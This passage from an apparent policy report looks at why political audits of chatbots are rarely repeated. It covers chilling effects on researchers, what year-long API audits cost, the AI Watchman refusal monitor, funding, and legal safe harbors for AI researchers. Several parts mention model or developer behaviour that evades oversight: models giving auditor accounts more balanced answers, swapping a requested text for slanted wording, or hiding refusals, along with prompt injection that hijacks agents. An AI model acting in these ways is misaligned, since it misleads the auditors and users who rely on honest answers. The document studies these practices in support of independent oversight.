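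*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that many academics ignore legal risk or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. *Web Scraping for Research* says these boards generally lack the expertise to do so. A cautious researcher may therefore drop a fairly safe audit while a colleague runs a riskier one without considering the risk.

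### Kempner's study of health researchers

Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, came closest to overcoming these difficulties, because she had a complete list of the people under attack. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed an amendment to cancel five grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), four of them for research on sexual behaviour. It failed by two votes. In October a congressional staff member sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed all the grants, defended them and cancelled none.

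Allowing for overlap, 162 scientists had been named in the controversy. Kempner interviewed 30 of them in 2005 and 2006, used their answers to write a questionnaire, and sent it to all 162. Eighty-two completed it.

| What respondents reported | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed sensitive words from later grant applications | 51% |
| Changed the research itself | 24% |
| – reframed studies to seem less political | 7% |
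| – dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% |
| Changed jobs or left the country or academia | 4 people |
| Felt only pride at being on the list | 10% |

One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Others avoided whole subjects, including abortion, condom use and the sexual health of adolescents. Only about a third thought the controversy had made them less likely to get NIH money. Kempner argues that many felt safe because they had already censored themselves. Because researchers changed their wording, nobody can measure the damage by searching the NIH's grant database for the words they dropped.

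Kempner thought the results could be biased in either direction. Three scientists refused to participate because they feared a subpoena for her data, while eight were eager to participate. About 20 people, or 24% of those who completed the survey, changed their research. If none of the 80 who did not complete it changed theirs, the true share would be 12%, and if all of them did, it would be 62%. Even 12% is a large share, given that nobody lost a grant in the controversy.

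The study also relied on respondents' memories of events two or three years earlier, and it had no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. Kempner accepts that she could not prove the controversy caused the changes. Seniority made no visible difference, but everyone on the list already led a grant, so the survey left out the students and junior staff who probably had the most to fear.

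### Recent surveys and interviews

Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield surveyed a much broader group for *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026). In autumn 2025 their organisation, Ithaka S+R, emailed more than 225,000 people at US universities and got 4,003 usable responses. About their work over the past five years, 20% of respondents said they had avoided some research topics because of state laws or policies. The share was 29% in the 21 states that restrict what universities can teach on subjects such as race and gender.

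The response rate was only about 3%, and people who were angry about the laws had more reason to answer. Some respondents may also have been thinking of the political climate in general. Some of the 20% must have been reacting to state policy in places without such laws, unless more than two-thirds of respondents worked in those 21 states. Still, the differences between fields make sense. Researchers in education and nursing, who often study race and gender, were more likely than social scientists to have avoided a topic, and mathematicians were much less likely. Computer scientists were about as likely as social scientists, but the survey included only 73, too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

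CITR's 2025 report is about technology research specifically. Rebekah Tromble, a co-founder of CITR, announced the main results in *New report on The State of Independent Technology Research* (2025). Of the researchers who responded, nearly 70% had faced threats to their safety or security, 60% had trouble getting essential data, and 85% named funding as their most significant challenge.

It is unclear how many people these percentages describe. *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025*, from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), draws on the voices of the coalition's members. *Independent tech researchers are under pressure*, from CAAD, a network that campaigns against climate disinformation, refers to interviews, surveys and case studies from nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, while Tromble mentions "dozens of interviews, surveys, and case studies". CITR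 has about 500 members, so the larger number may count members rather than responses. Researchers who have had trouble with a company or a politician have a good reason to join CITR, and those who have quit the field have little reason to stay. The 70% also counts people who faced threats, whether or not they changed their work.

Doe and Whittaker asked people what they had changed in their work after threats. The 112 respondents answered an open invitation that circulated online in December 2025 and January 2026. Four-fifths were security researchers, who look for flaws in software or track criminals, and the rest were journalists. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of those did not retract or change their work. Of the security researchers threatened by criminals, 85% left their work unchanged.

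Yet 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats had affected their work. People have strong reasons to defend finished work, but they can easily drop an idea without anyone noticing. The 44% figure is therefore more relevant to repeated audits than the low rate of retraction, because each new round is work the auditor has not yet done and can quietly skip.

For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withheld findings. The researchers named contract law, usually a website's terms of service, more often than any other source of legal risk. *Above the Parapets*, a summary from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers,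 adds that the risk is getting worse in social computing, the field that includes audits of platforms, as political threats increase. Park and Thomas chose researchers who had already dealt with legal risk, so the interviews explain how threats stop research but not how often they do.

### Universities' posts about disinformation

Counting what institutions publish avoids some of the problems of asking people about fear. In *The Global Decline of Research Communications in the Disinformation Field*, Shultz (2025) collected 507 posts on X by universities and academic journals between June 2024 and June 2025 that contained words such as "disinformation", "propaganda" or "content moderation". Immediately after the US election in November 2024, American universities' output of such posts fell to 17–23% of its earlier level. Output from journals and foreign universities fell much less.

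Shultz also counted posts about cancer, diabetes and similar subjects from the same groups of institutions and found no lasting fall, so the universities had not simply stopped using X. Unlike interest in cancer, however, interest in disinformation rises before an election and drops afterwards, especially in the country that is voting. Comparing the same accounts after the 2020 election would help separate fear from fading interest. The numbers are also small, with only 63 posts from public universities in the whole year.

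To protect individual researchers, Shultz left out their accounts. Press officers may have gone quiet while researchers continued their work, so his figures are better evidence about universities' publicity than about their research.

### What this means for chatbot audits

None of these studies appears to have sampled people who audit chatbots' political answers as a separate group. Some of CITR's respondents study AI, but the published percentages combine them with people who study social media.

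Auditors of chatbots may well attract less abuse than researchers who study false stories on social media. Those researchers often accuse identifiable people of spreading the stories, and those people may have followers who will retaliate. An audit of ChatGPT criticises a company's product, and few voters will feel personally accused when the Washington Post reports that a model leans left. An audit of Grok may be riskier, because its owner has millions of devoted followers.

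The number of one-off audits also suggests that fear is not the main obstacle. Fear of harassment should deter a first audit about as much as a fifth, yet plenty of people run a first one. Harassment could explain why so few audits are repeated if many auditors gave up after being abused for publishing, but no such case seems to be publicly known. The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence, because victims have reasons to keep quiet.

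A survey could settle much of the question of whether harassment deters political audits. Like Kempner's study, it would start with a complete list, in this case of everyone who had published a test of chatbots' political answers since 2023. It would also need a comparison group who had tested the same models on something less divisive, such as medical advice, because both groups face similar API costs and similar difficulty publishing a repeat. Researchers would ask each person whether they had planned another round, whether they had run it and, if not, what had stopped them, and would mention harassment only after that. If political auditors had given up no more often than the comparison group, harassment could not explain much.

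However, the political group might be too small. If 20% of medical auditors and 35% of political auditors had dropped a planned round, the survey would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

This design would still miss people who had never published an audit. Ethics applications and rejected or unused grant proposals would identify some of them, because they record a project before anyone abandons it. Professional associations could reach others. In spring 2025, the American Political Science Association surveyed current and former members about the effects of government policy (APSA 2025). A later survey with a few questions about chatbots would reach many of the people most likely to run political audits.

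### Support from employers and colleagues

The Association of Internet Researchers warns in its guide to risky research (AoIR, 2025) that a scholar can follow all its advice and still face serious threats. Much therefore depends on the employer. Ruediger and colleagues found that academics trusted their department heads most to defend their freedom to do research and their governing boards least, with 37% disagreeing that their board would defend it. This matters because a hostile politician is more likely to call the president or the board than the department head.

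Legal help has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence comes from interviews. In *Above the Parapets*, researchers who hired their own lawyers mostly reported good experiences. One lawyer told Pisaniello and colleagues that companies often dropped a threat as soon as a lawyer replied. University lawyers were less reliable. Some protected researchers in court, but others put the university's interests first. One interviewee described a university that gave in to political pressure, closed whole research programmes and laid people off. A security researcher told Doe and Whittaker about delaying publication because the company would not have supported a legal fight. CITR recommends a legal review before publication and can put researchers in touch with lawyers who do this for free.

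Journalists have more organised help than researchers, but a survey by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, found that they had only moderate confidence in their organisations' ability to deal with outside harassment. Media Defence, a charity, surveyed journalists whose legal cases it had supported. In its *2025 journalists impact survey*, 95% of respondents were still working in journalism, and 52% said the charity's support was their main means of paying legal fees. The survey had only 23 respondents and no comparison group, and those who had left journalism were probably less likely to reply.

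Another form of protection is to ensure that work continues even if one person is silenced. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, lets threatened reporters store their unfinished investigations so that colleagues can continue them. In its *Exclusive Global Survey* (2026), 75% of members felt safer or less isolated as a result. Two-thirds reported a change after they announced their membership, most notably fewer threats or less aggression from the people they were investigating. These figures may not apply to academics, because Forbidden Stories surveyed its own members about its own service, and some of them had survived shootings or kidnappings.

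Chatbot auditors could easily copy the idea. Two teams in different countries could share their prompts, scripts and the chatbots' past answers. If one team had to stop, the other could send the next week's questions.

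## What auditing costs and who pays for it

Auditing models repeatedly also requires continued funding, which 85% of the technology researchers who responded to CITR's survey named as their most significant challenge. A single test of chatbots' political answers can cost less than the price of a lunch, but a sustained audit would probably cost several hundred thousand dollars a year, mostly in wages.

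### Why one round of questions is not enough

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newly released models had become less willing to argue for things like radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and now almost never complied with such requests. Google's had got worse, and Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them. Anyone relying on the earlier generation's results would have trusted Gemini too much.

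A model can also change while its name stays the same. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin reports that the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one in January. The company had announced the switch, but a customer who missed the announcement would have kept recording answers under the old model's name. Chauvin wants providers to disclose all such changes and to return the probabilities behind each word of an answer, which would help outsiders notice small changes cheaply.

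Each of the four difficulties that Metaxa and Engler list makes an audit more expensive. The auditor has to keep repeating the prompts because models change, and can't collect a missed week's answers later because they disappear. Companies wrap the model in other software, so the auditor should test the app as well as the API, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) did in an audit of online harms that measured the difference between the two. The auditor should also pose as several kinds of user, because chatbots adapt to the user, and posing as three kinds triples the number of prompts.

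Models also give different answers to the same prompt, which is why Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt fifteen to twenty-five times. If a model refuses a question half the time, twenty repetitions still leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Averaging over 400 topics reduces the margin from this variation to about one point. An auditor can therefore detect a general shift in refusals fairly easily, but needs a large change, or many more repetitions, to be sure of a shift on abortion alone.

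### The price of a year

Suppose an auditor writes one question on each of 400 topics and asks each of six models every question twenty times a week. That makes 400 × 20 × 6 × 52 = 2,496,000 answers a year, or 416,000 per model.

Companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that Anthropic says averages about three-quarters of an English word. If a question takes 100 tokens and an answer 500 (about 375 words), each model processes 41.6 million tokens of questions a year and generates 208 million tokens of answers. The prices below date from around the start of December 2026 and come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

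| Model | Price per million tokens (question / answer) | Cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $10,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $8,700 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $4,300 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $3,200 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 | $2,200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $100 |
| All six | | $29,300 |

The companies have offered half-price rates for requests that can wait, which would bring the total below $15,000. At full price, a test about the size of the Washington Post's, with thirty questions put five times to each of six models, would cost roughly $11, and the Oversight Board's 14,000 queries would cost about $165. Google lets people use some smaller models for free, but it uses the content of free requests to improve its products, so an auditor who wants to keep some questions secret should pay.

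The $29,300 estimate is for models that answer without reasoning first or searching the web. Companies charge for reasoning as part of the answer. If each answer needed another 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the total would rise to about $114,000. One web search per question would add about $27,000 in fees. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge for the text that a search retrieves. At 8,000 tokens per search, the amount OpenAI bills for two of its older small models, that text would add another $67,000. An auditor who wants to know what voters see needs to include search, since many voters use chatbots to look up candidates.

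Someone then has to code the answers. A cheap model such as GPT-6 Luna could code all 2.5 million for about $300, and GPT-6 Astra could do it for about $27,000. People should also check a sample. If two reviewers each checked 1% of the answers, at a minute per answer, the work would take 832 hours in total and cost about $25,000 at $30 an hour.

Testing the apps is the expensive part because OpenAI and Anthropic forbid the use of scripts in them. At three minutes an answer, typing all 2.5 million questions by hand would keep 62 people busy full time. A more realistic plan is to put thirty questions to six apps every week, a test NewsGuard ran once for NPR. This would take nine hours a week, but with each question asked only once per app each week, it would catch only large changes.

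| Item | Basic version | With reasoning, search and a better coding model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers through APIs | $29,000 | $208,000 |
| Automatic coding | $300 | $27,000 |
| Human checks | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| App tests by hand | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| A programmer and a researcher | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Total | about $320,000 | about $525,000 |

The salaries are a rough guess for an American university, including benefits but not the overheads that universities add to grants. In the basic version, wages would still be by far the largest item even if the guess were a third too high. Wages are also the main financial difference between running one audit and running a hundred. A doctoral student who runs a single test already has a stipend and gets a paper out of it, while a monitoring project has to pay a programmer through months when no model changes and there is nothing to publish.

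The auditor also cannot fix a budget in advance, because model prices change. Gemini 4 Carbon's price doubled on 1 December, when a promotion ended, while Claude Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less than the version before it. Storage is not a problem, since a year of answers would take up about five gigabytes, which fits on a phone.

### AI Watchman

AI Watchman is the closest existing project to the one costed above. Danaé Metaxa built it with Yunlang Dai, Emma Lurie and Sorelle Friedler. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works and reports its findings from its first summer.

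The team took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and added twenty that censors often remove from the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics, saved a fixed version of each so that later edits would not affect the results, and machine-translated the pages into Chinese. AI Watchman sends each page to a model after the words "repeat after me:" and records whether the model repeats it. Wikipedia's editors aim for a neutral tone, so a refusal is more likely to be caused by the subject than by inflammatory wording.

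The system queries GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek (in English and Chinese) through their APIs. It also runs the pages through a filter that OpenAI offers to developers, and combines the filter's results with GPT's answers to approximate what ChatGPT would do. In 2025 it queried the models every two weeks, because one round took about ten days. Metaxa and Engler describe the queries as weekly in 2026.

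#### Refusal rates

GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-4.1 3.9%. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.4%, mostly for violence, including a passage about the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Refusal rates varied widely by subject. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American politicians.

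GPT-4.1's figure needs careful interpretation because about 70% of its refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. The team shortened such pages and tried again before counting a refusal. Length may not have been the real cause, because GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long but repeated more than 380 longer texts.

#### Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. News coverage of the war in Gaza and ceasefire talks was heavy at the time. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication on 3 September.

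The 20% figure for abortion amounted to only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". AI Watchman sends each page only once per round, so the team checked the result by sending four pages to GPT-4.1 another hundred times each.

| Page | Result in the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 (in the other 12, the model avoided the request without saying so) |
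| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker | Not refused | 0 |

The third page, "Anti-abortion movements", shows why repetition matters. GPT-4.1 refused it three times out of four when it was sent repeatedly, but never in the regular rounds. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. The repeats show how GPT-4.1 behaved after the change, but nobody had sent the same pages a hundred times before it, so the evidence that refusals used to be rarer rests on single answers. Still, if the model had always refused this page 75% of the time, the probability of three rounds in a row without a refusal would have been under 2%. The team describes no such check for Israel, so that finding is weaker.

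#### What the record cannot prove

AI Watchman cannot establish why a model changed. OpenAI announced no new policy on abortion, and the timing of the Texas bill may be a coincidence. With 52 categories tracked and controversial news every week, some jumps in refusals will coincide with news events by chance. A document from inside OpenAI, or the same pattern around several similar bills, would be much better evidence of a link.

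The project also measures only one kind of behaviour, so a model that repeats an article about immigration might still give one-sided advice on the subject. The automatic count also leaves out unstated refusals. When the team asked DeepSeek to repeat a page about Taiwan, it produced different text calling the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 often offers a neutral summary or leaves out a passage. If companies replace open refusals with this kind of answer, AI Watchman's refusal rate will fall even though users get no more of what they asked for. The team built software to identify such answers but found it too much work to run every time. The team also had to rewrite nearly all of its list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 came out.

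Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year in API fees. Repeating each round twenty times would raise that to between $224,000 and $286,000, far more than the $29,300 calculated above for twice as many models. AI Watchman costs more because it has nearly eight times as many prompts, and because the model has to read and then write out pages that average about 6,000 tokens. A team with little money could therefore save more by asking short questions than by dropping a model. It could also ask every question five times a week and repeat a question a hundred times only when its answers change.

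### When more questions can replace access

Auditors often ask companies for deeper access to their models, but more queries may sometimes work just as well. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure this trade-off by simulating auditors with different amounts of access, data and compute. Access ranged from seeing only a model's answers to seeing its internal calculations. Data was the number of queries or examples, and compute was the size of the program that analysed the results.

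They set the simulated auditors three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The auditor estimated how differently a small model treated two groups. More queries and more compute helped most, and seeing inside the model helped little.
- **Manipulation.** The auditor had to notice when a developer secretly reported a model's answer to a different input. With only the model's yes-or-no outputs, the auditor did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access mattered most.
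- **Lying.** The auditor had to tell lies from honest replies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 3,000 examples with no inside view scored 0.90, and 100 examples with a view of one internal layer scored 0.92. Both resources together scored 0.98. On kinds of lies the auditor had not trained on, scores fell to 0.67 on average, even with full access.

None of these was a political audit, and the first two used tiny models with five inputs, so the numbers will not carry over, but the logic of the fairness task still applies. Goyal and colleagues point out that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of a model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it from the outputs alone. The same is true of the difference in how often a model refuses requests about one party and about another. For most political questions, then, an auditor with enough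 money for queries has little need for a company's permission to look inside the model.

Spending more on queries does not always help an auditor detect manipulation. If a company recognised an auditor's account and gave it more balanced answers than the public gets, a million more queries from that account would produce the same misleading results. The auditor would do better to send some questions from accounts the company cannot identify, or to compare results with another team.

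### Where the money could come from

American academics would normally ask the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund audits like these. In April 2025 the NSF said it would no longer support research meant to combat misinformation if the work could be used to restrict Americans' protected speech, and began cancelling grants. By May it had ended more than a thousand, many on diversity and others on misinformation. According to SciPinion's *The State of Science Funding in 2026*, the NSF made 25% fewer new research awards in 2025. Congress has so far rejected the deepest cuts the White House wanted, but the president's budget request for 2027 proposes more. Metaxa and Engler want a future administration to revive the NSF's social science directorate and start a programme on the information ecosystem that would include monitoring chatbots.

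An audit of which political subjects chatbots refuse to discuss could count as research on censorship, which the administration says it opposes, rather than on misinformation. But an applicant can't know how an official will read the proposal, and SciPinion notes that the NSF has revised its reviews to favour the government's priorities. The agency also now pays more of its grants as a lump sum at the start, so it awards fewer, though a lump sum would suit a monitoring project better than yearly payments that depend on each budget.

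Foundations have enough money to fund a monitor. In October 2025, ten of them, including MacArthur and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and society, including democracy. A monitor costing $400,000 a year would use 0.4% of that. Sustaining that funding is harder, because foundations tend to make grants for a few years and like to start new projects, while a monitor becomes more valuable the longer it runs.

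AI companies give smaller amounts. OpenAI's $1,000 in research credits would pay for about four weeks of running the three OpenAI models in the table above. Metaxa and Engler ask companies to make research cheaper. A standard discount for every academic would be safer than a grant, because a company could not easily withdraw it from one critic.

Politically aligned funders may be the most likely to pay, since they have the strongest interest in the result. A conservative donor might pay to expose a model's left-leaning bias, and a progressive one to expose refusals on abortion. But such donors usually want a particular finding and have little reason to fund further rounds once they have it. A monitor could reassure readers by taking equal sums from both sides, but it would then lose half its income if either donor left.

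Newsrooms pay for tests out of the budget for stories, and finding that a chatbot still leans left in the fifth month of testing is not news. A newspaper can keep a long record if its editors care enough, as The Washington Post did with its database of fatal police shootings, which it maintained for ten years until the end of 2024. Money is also short. In July 2025 Congress withdrew $1.1 billion from public broadcasting, which hurt NPR's member stations more than NPR itself.

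### Does "undone science" explain the gap?

Sociologists use the term "undone science" for research that civil society groups want but that goes unfunded or ignored because no powerful body wants it. Scott Frickel, David Hess and four colleagues developed the idea in a 2010 paper. Research can go undone without anyone forbidding it, simply because the people who set research agendas have other priorities.

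A one-off chatbot audit shows that something happened on a particular day, and the company can reply that it has since updated the model. Residents near oil refineries who suspected that the air was making them ill faced the same problem. They collected samples in plastic buckets when the smell was bad, but each sample covered a few minutes, and official standards mostly use averages over a day or a year. Companies and regulators could therefore dismiss the samples as snapshots.

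The term does not fit one-off tests of political slant, which universities and newspapers keep producing, but it fits sustained monitoring better. Companies have their own tests and would rather not have a public archive of their mistakes. President Trump's order on "woke" AI shows that the government cares how models answer, but an independent record could embarrass it by showing that a model had moved towards the government's views. Voters might want the record if they knew what they were missing, but the Oversight Board warns that users may not realise how much models differ, because bias in a model is hard to detect.

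By contrast, an independent group has spent more than a year monitoring how well AI models write code. Its website, AI Stupid Level, tests 28 models on a fixed schedule, has made more than 203,000 runs since August 2025 and says it takes no money from AI providers. It helps that a computer can mark the tests and that developers notice when a model gets worse because their programs stop working, whereas voters have no similar signal that an answer is slanted.

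But perhaps few researchers have asked for the money, because academics get more credit for new methods than for maintaining old ones. There is no public list of rejected proposals to check this against. A foundation could find out fairly cheaply by offering $400,000 a year for five years and counting the serious applications. Twenty good applications would mean that lack of money had been holding researchers back, while only two would mean that the problem lay more with careers or fear.

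### One monitor or several?

Metaxa and Engler want foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure for monitoring. If ten teams each bought the 2.5 million answers costed above, they would spend $293,000 between them on the same data. One team could instead buy the answers for $29,300 and let the others analyse them. Small colleges and local newspapers could then study chatbots without paying for prompts. AI Watchman already publishes its code and results.

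A university could run the monitor. The University of Michigan has run a survey of American families' incomes since 1968, with money from several government agencies, and Metaxa and Engler mention such long-running surveys as a model for AI research. A nonprofit could hire programmers more easily but would have no university to help defend it if somebody sued. A government agency would have the steadiest budget and perhaps the power to demand records. Metaxa and Engler think monitoring would be essential to any future American technology regulator. But an agency's monitor would not be independent of politicians, and its questions might change after every election.

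One objection to a central monitor is that it gives opponents a single target. A committee in Congress could subpoena it, a donor could drop it, or a company could close its account, and everyone who relied on its data would lose access. Other researchers lost data this way when Facebook shut down the Ad Observatory. The Stanford Internet Observatory also faced this kind of attack. A company could also train its models to do well on the monitor's questions once they were well known.

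Dividing the repetitions among several teams could avoid much of this. Four teams in different countries could each ask every question five times, instead of one team asking it twenty times, for the same API bill. If one team had to stop, the others would still collect fifteen answers per question, the lowest number Metaxa and Engler recommend. If a company gave one team more flattering answers than the rest, the teams would see the difference. They would need more staff than a single centre, perhaps an extra part-time programmer each, which might add about $150,000 a year.

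The four teams would still share one weakness, since critics can attack whoever wrote the list of questions. The teams could agree on a core list, add questions of their own and keep some of them secret. If one team were at a conservative institute and another at a progressive one, critics would find it harder to call the core list partisan.

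## What a safe harbor would protect

Spreading an audit over four teams helps if one loses its account, but a company that objected to the whole project could close all four. A safe harbor would rule this out. It is a promise, made by a company or written into law, not to punish people for good-faith research done under stated conditions. A company can offer a legal safe harbor, which bars lawsuits, a technical one, which bars account suspensions, or both.

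### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues found few protections for researchers in developers' policies and proposed both kinds in the same paper. They wrote the promises so that a company could publish them.

In the legal part, the company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules it sets for outsiders who look for flaws. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up copyright claims over bypassed safeguards, and waives any terms of use that would forbid the work. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith.

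In the technical part, the company promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It may not restrict research merely because the results could hurt its interests. It must also offer an access programme with independent review, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement for wrongly suspended researchers.

Anyone can qualify, including a journalist or a student, because the protection depends on conduct rather than credentials. Researchers must test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and leave other people's data alone. They must also report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

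Longpre and colleagues based their definition of good faith on the US Justice Department's definition for security research, which requires testers to avoid harm and to use what they learn mainly to promote security or safety. They extended it from security flaws to "any unwanted behavior in the AI system" that a company's usage policy normally disallows.

They thought it most important that the company not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. If a dispute reached court, a judge would decide afterwards whether the researcher had followed the rules. They suggested two procedures for researchers' accounts. Under pre-review, a university or nonprofit approves researchers, gives them access through its own API key, and answers for any misuse. Under post-review, researchers start work without approval and can appeal if the company suspends their accounts.

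If an appeal takes three weeks, someone who audits a chatbot every week permanently loses three weeks of answers. Pre-review avoids this gap, but it shows the company which prompts come from auditors, so the company could give auditors more balanced answers than the public gets. An auditor could check for this with a second, unlabelled account, if the safe harbor allowed one.

### The open letter and the companies' response

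In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. The letter, quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), asked for a legal safe harbor covering "AI safety, security, and trustworthiness research". It also asked for independent reviewers to handle researchers' applications for access, so that companies could not select their own evaluators.

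The largest developers had already made a similar promise at the White House in July 2023, when they agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by six of the paper's authors, concluded that the developers had kept this promise unevenly and that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

Two companies offered partial protections by the time of the letter. OpenAI had made its promise on academic safety research, and the Canadian developer Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing" of its API, though Longpre and colleagues noted that Cohere had made no explicit legal promise.

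Anthropic runs a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. In the scheme's May 2026 policy, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research or responsible disclosure. But Anthropic alone decides what counts as good faith, and the scheme excludes problems with what its models say, which people can report by email instead. Participants must register with a special email address, may not keep any data they collect, and may not tell anyone about a flaw until Anthropic confirms in writing that they can. These conditions are reasonable for somebody who has found a way into Anthropic's servers, but a political auditor has to keep the models' answers and publish them.

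OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty in March for safety problems, such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, as well as breaches of content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". A test that earns no reward could still have legal protection. OpenAI's 2024 promise may therefore cover a professor who studies political slant, but a newspaper has less reason to rely on it because it is about academic research.

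Anthropic's usage policy also invites users to report answers they consider biased, but the invitation does not include any protection for people who search for bias systematically.

### What earlier safe harbors achieved

#### Computer security

The proposal borrows most of its rules from computer security, where researchers had long faced legal threats for reporting flaws. Their position gradually improved as companies published disclosure policies and researchers won an exemption from the copyright rule on bypassing safeguards. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers, and HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, introduced a standard promise called the Gold Standard Safe Harbor.

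According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes on its platform now adopt the Gold Standard unless they opt out. An unofficial count, pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), put adoption across the public directory at only 29% in May. Most of the other programmes used their own legal wording, which pwnkit considered weaker but which may still offer some protection. Legal threats also continue, and about half of Doe and Whittaker's respondents had received one.

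Companies also have a stronger reason to protect security researchers than political auditors. A bank wants to hear about a security flaw in its website before a thief finds it, and it will usually agree with the researcher that the flaw is real. An auditor who reports that a model leans left gives its developer a disputed finding and some bad publicity. OpenAI and Anthropic measure their own models' bias, so they might welcome some outside tests, but they would lose less by ignoring them than a bank would by ignoring a security flaw.

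#### Social media

In August 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to change its terms so that journalists and researchers could collect public information automatically and open temporary accounts for research. The change would have covered only work meant to inform the public about matters of public concern, and only if they protected users' privacy. Facebook did not adopt the proposal, and three years later it disabled the accounts of the Ad Observatory's researchers.

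US senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2022 and again in 2023. It would have given approved researchers access to platforms' internal data. It would also have shielded researchers who followed privacy rules from legal liability for automatically collecting public content. Neither version became law. The bill dealt with sites where users post things for one another to see, so it probably would not have covered a stand-alone chatbot.

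### Newer frameworks and bills

In January, HackerOne (2026) announced a second standard promise, this time for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith researchers, exempts them from conflicting terms of use and supports them if others sue. Unlike the Gold Standard, it applies only if the organisation switches it on. HackerOne named no adopters in the announcement. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean that Anthropic has adopted the promise.

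HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said the Justice Department's policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI. Cohen said that without it, the industry had to do the groundwork itself.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, also supported a safe harbor. It argued that outside testers can be more numerous and have more varied backgrounds than a company's staff or contractors. The law on advanced AI that California passed later that year protects employees who report dangers but has no equivalent protection for outside researchers.

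The broadest promise is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to meeting the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. The evaluators must protect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, and Meta has refused. But the promise seems to cover only evaluators whom the company has given access under the code.

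American bills concentrate on disasters. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes the July version of a federal bill that would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers to assess catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The summary mentions no protection for researchers without a licence.

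The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models, again for catastrophic risk. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the House version lacks the requirement and that the two chambers have until January 5 to agree. Neither proposal would cover a test of how chatbots discuss immigration.

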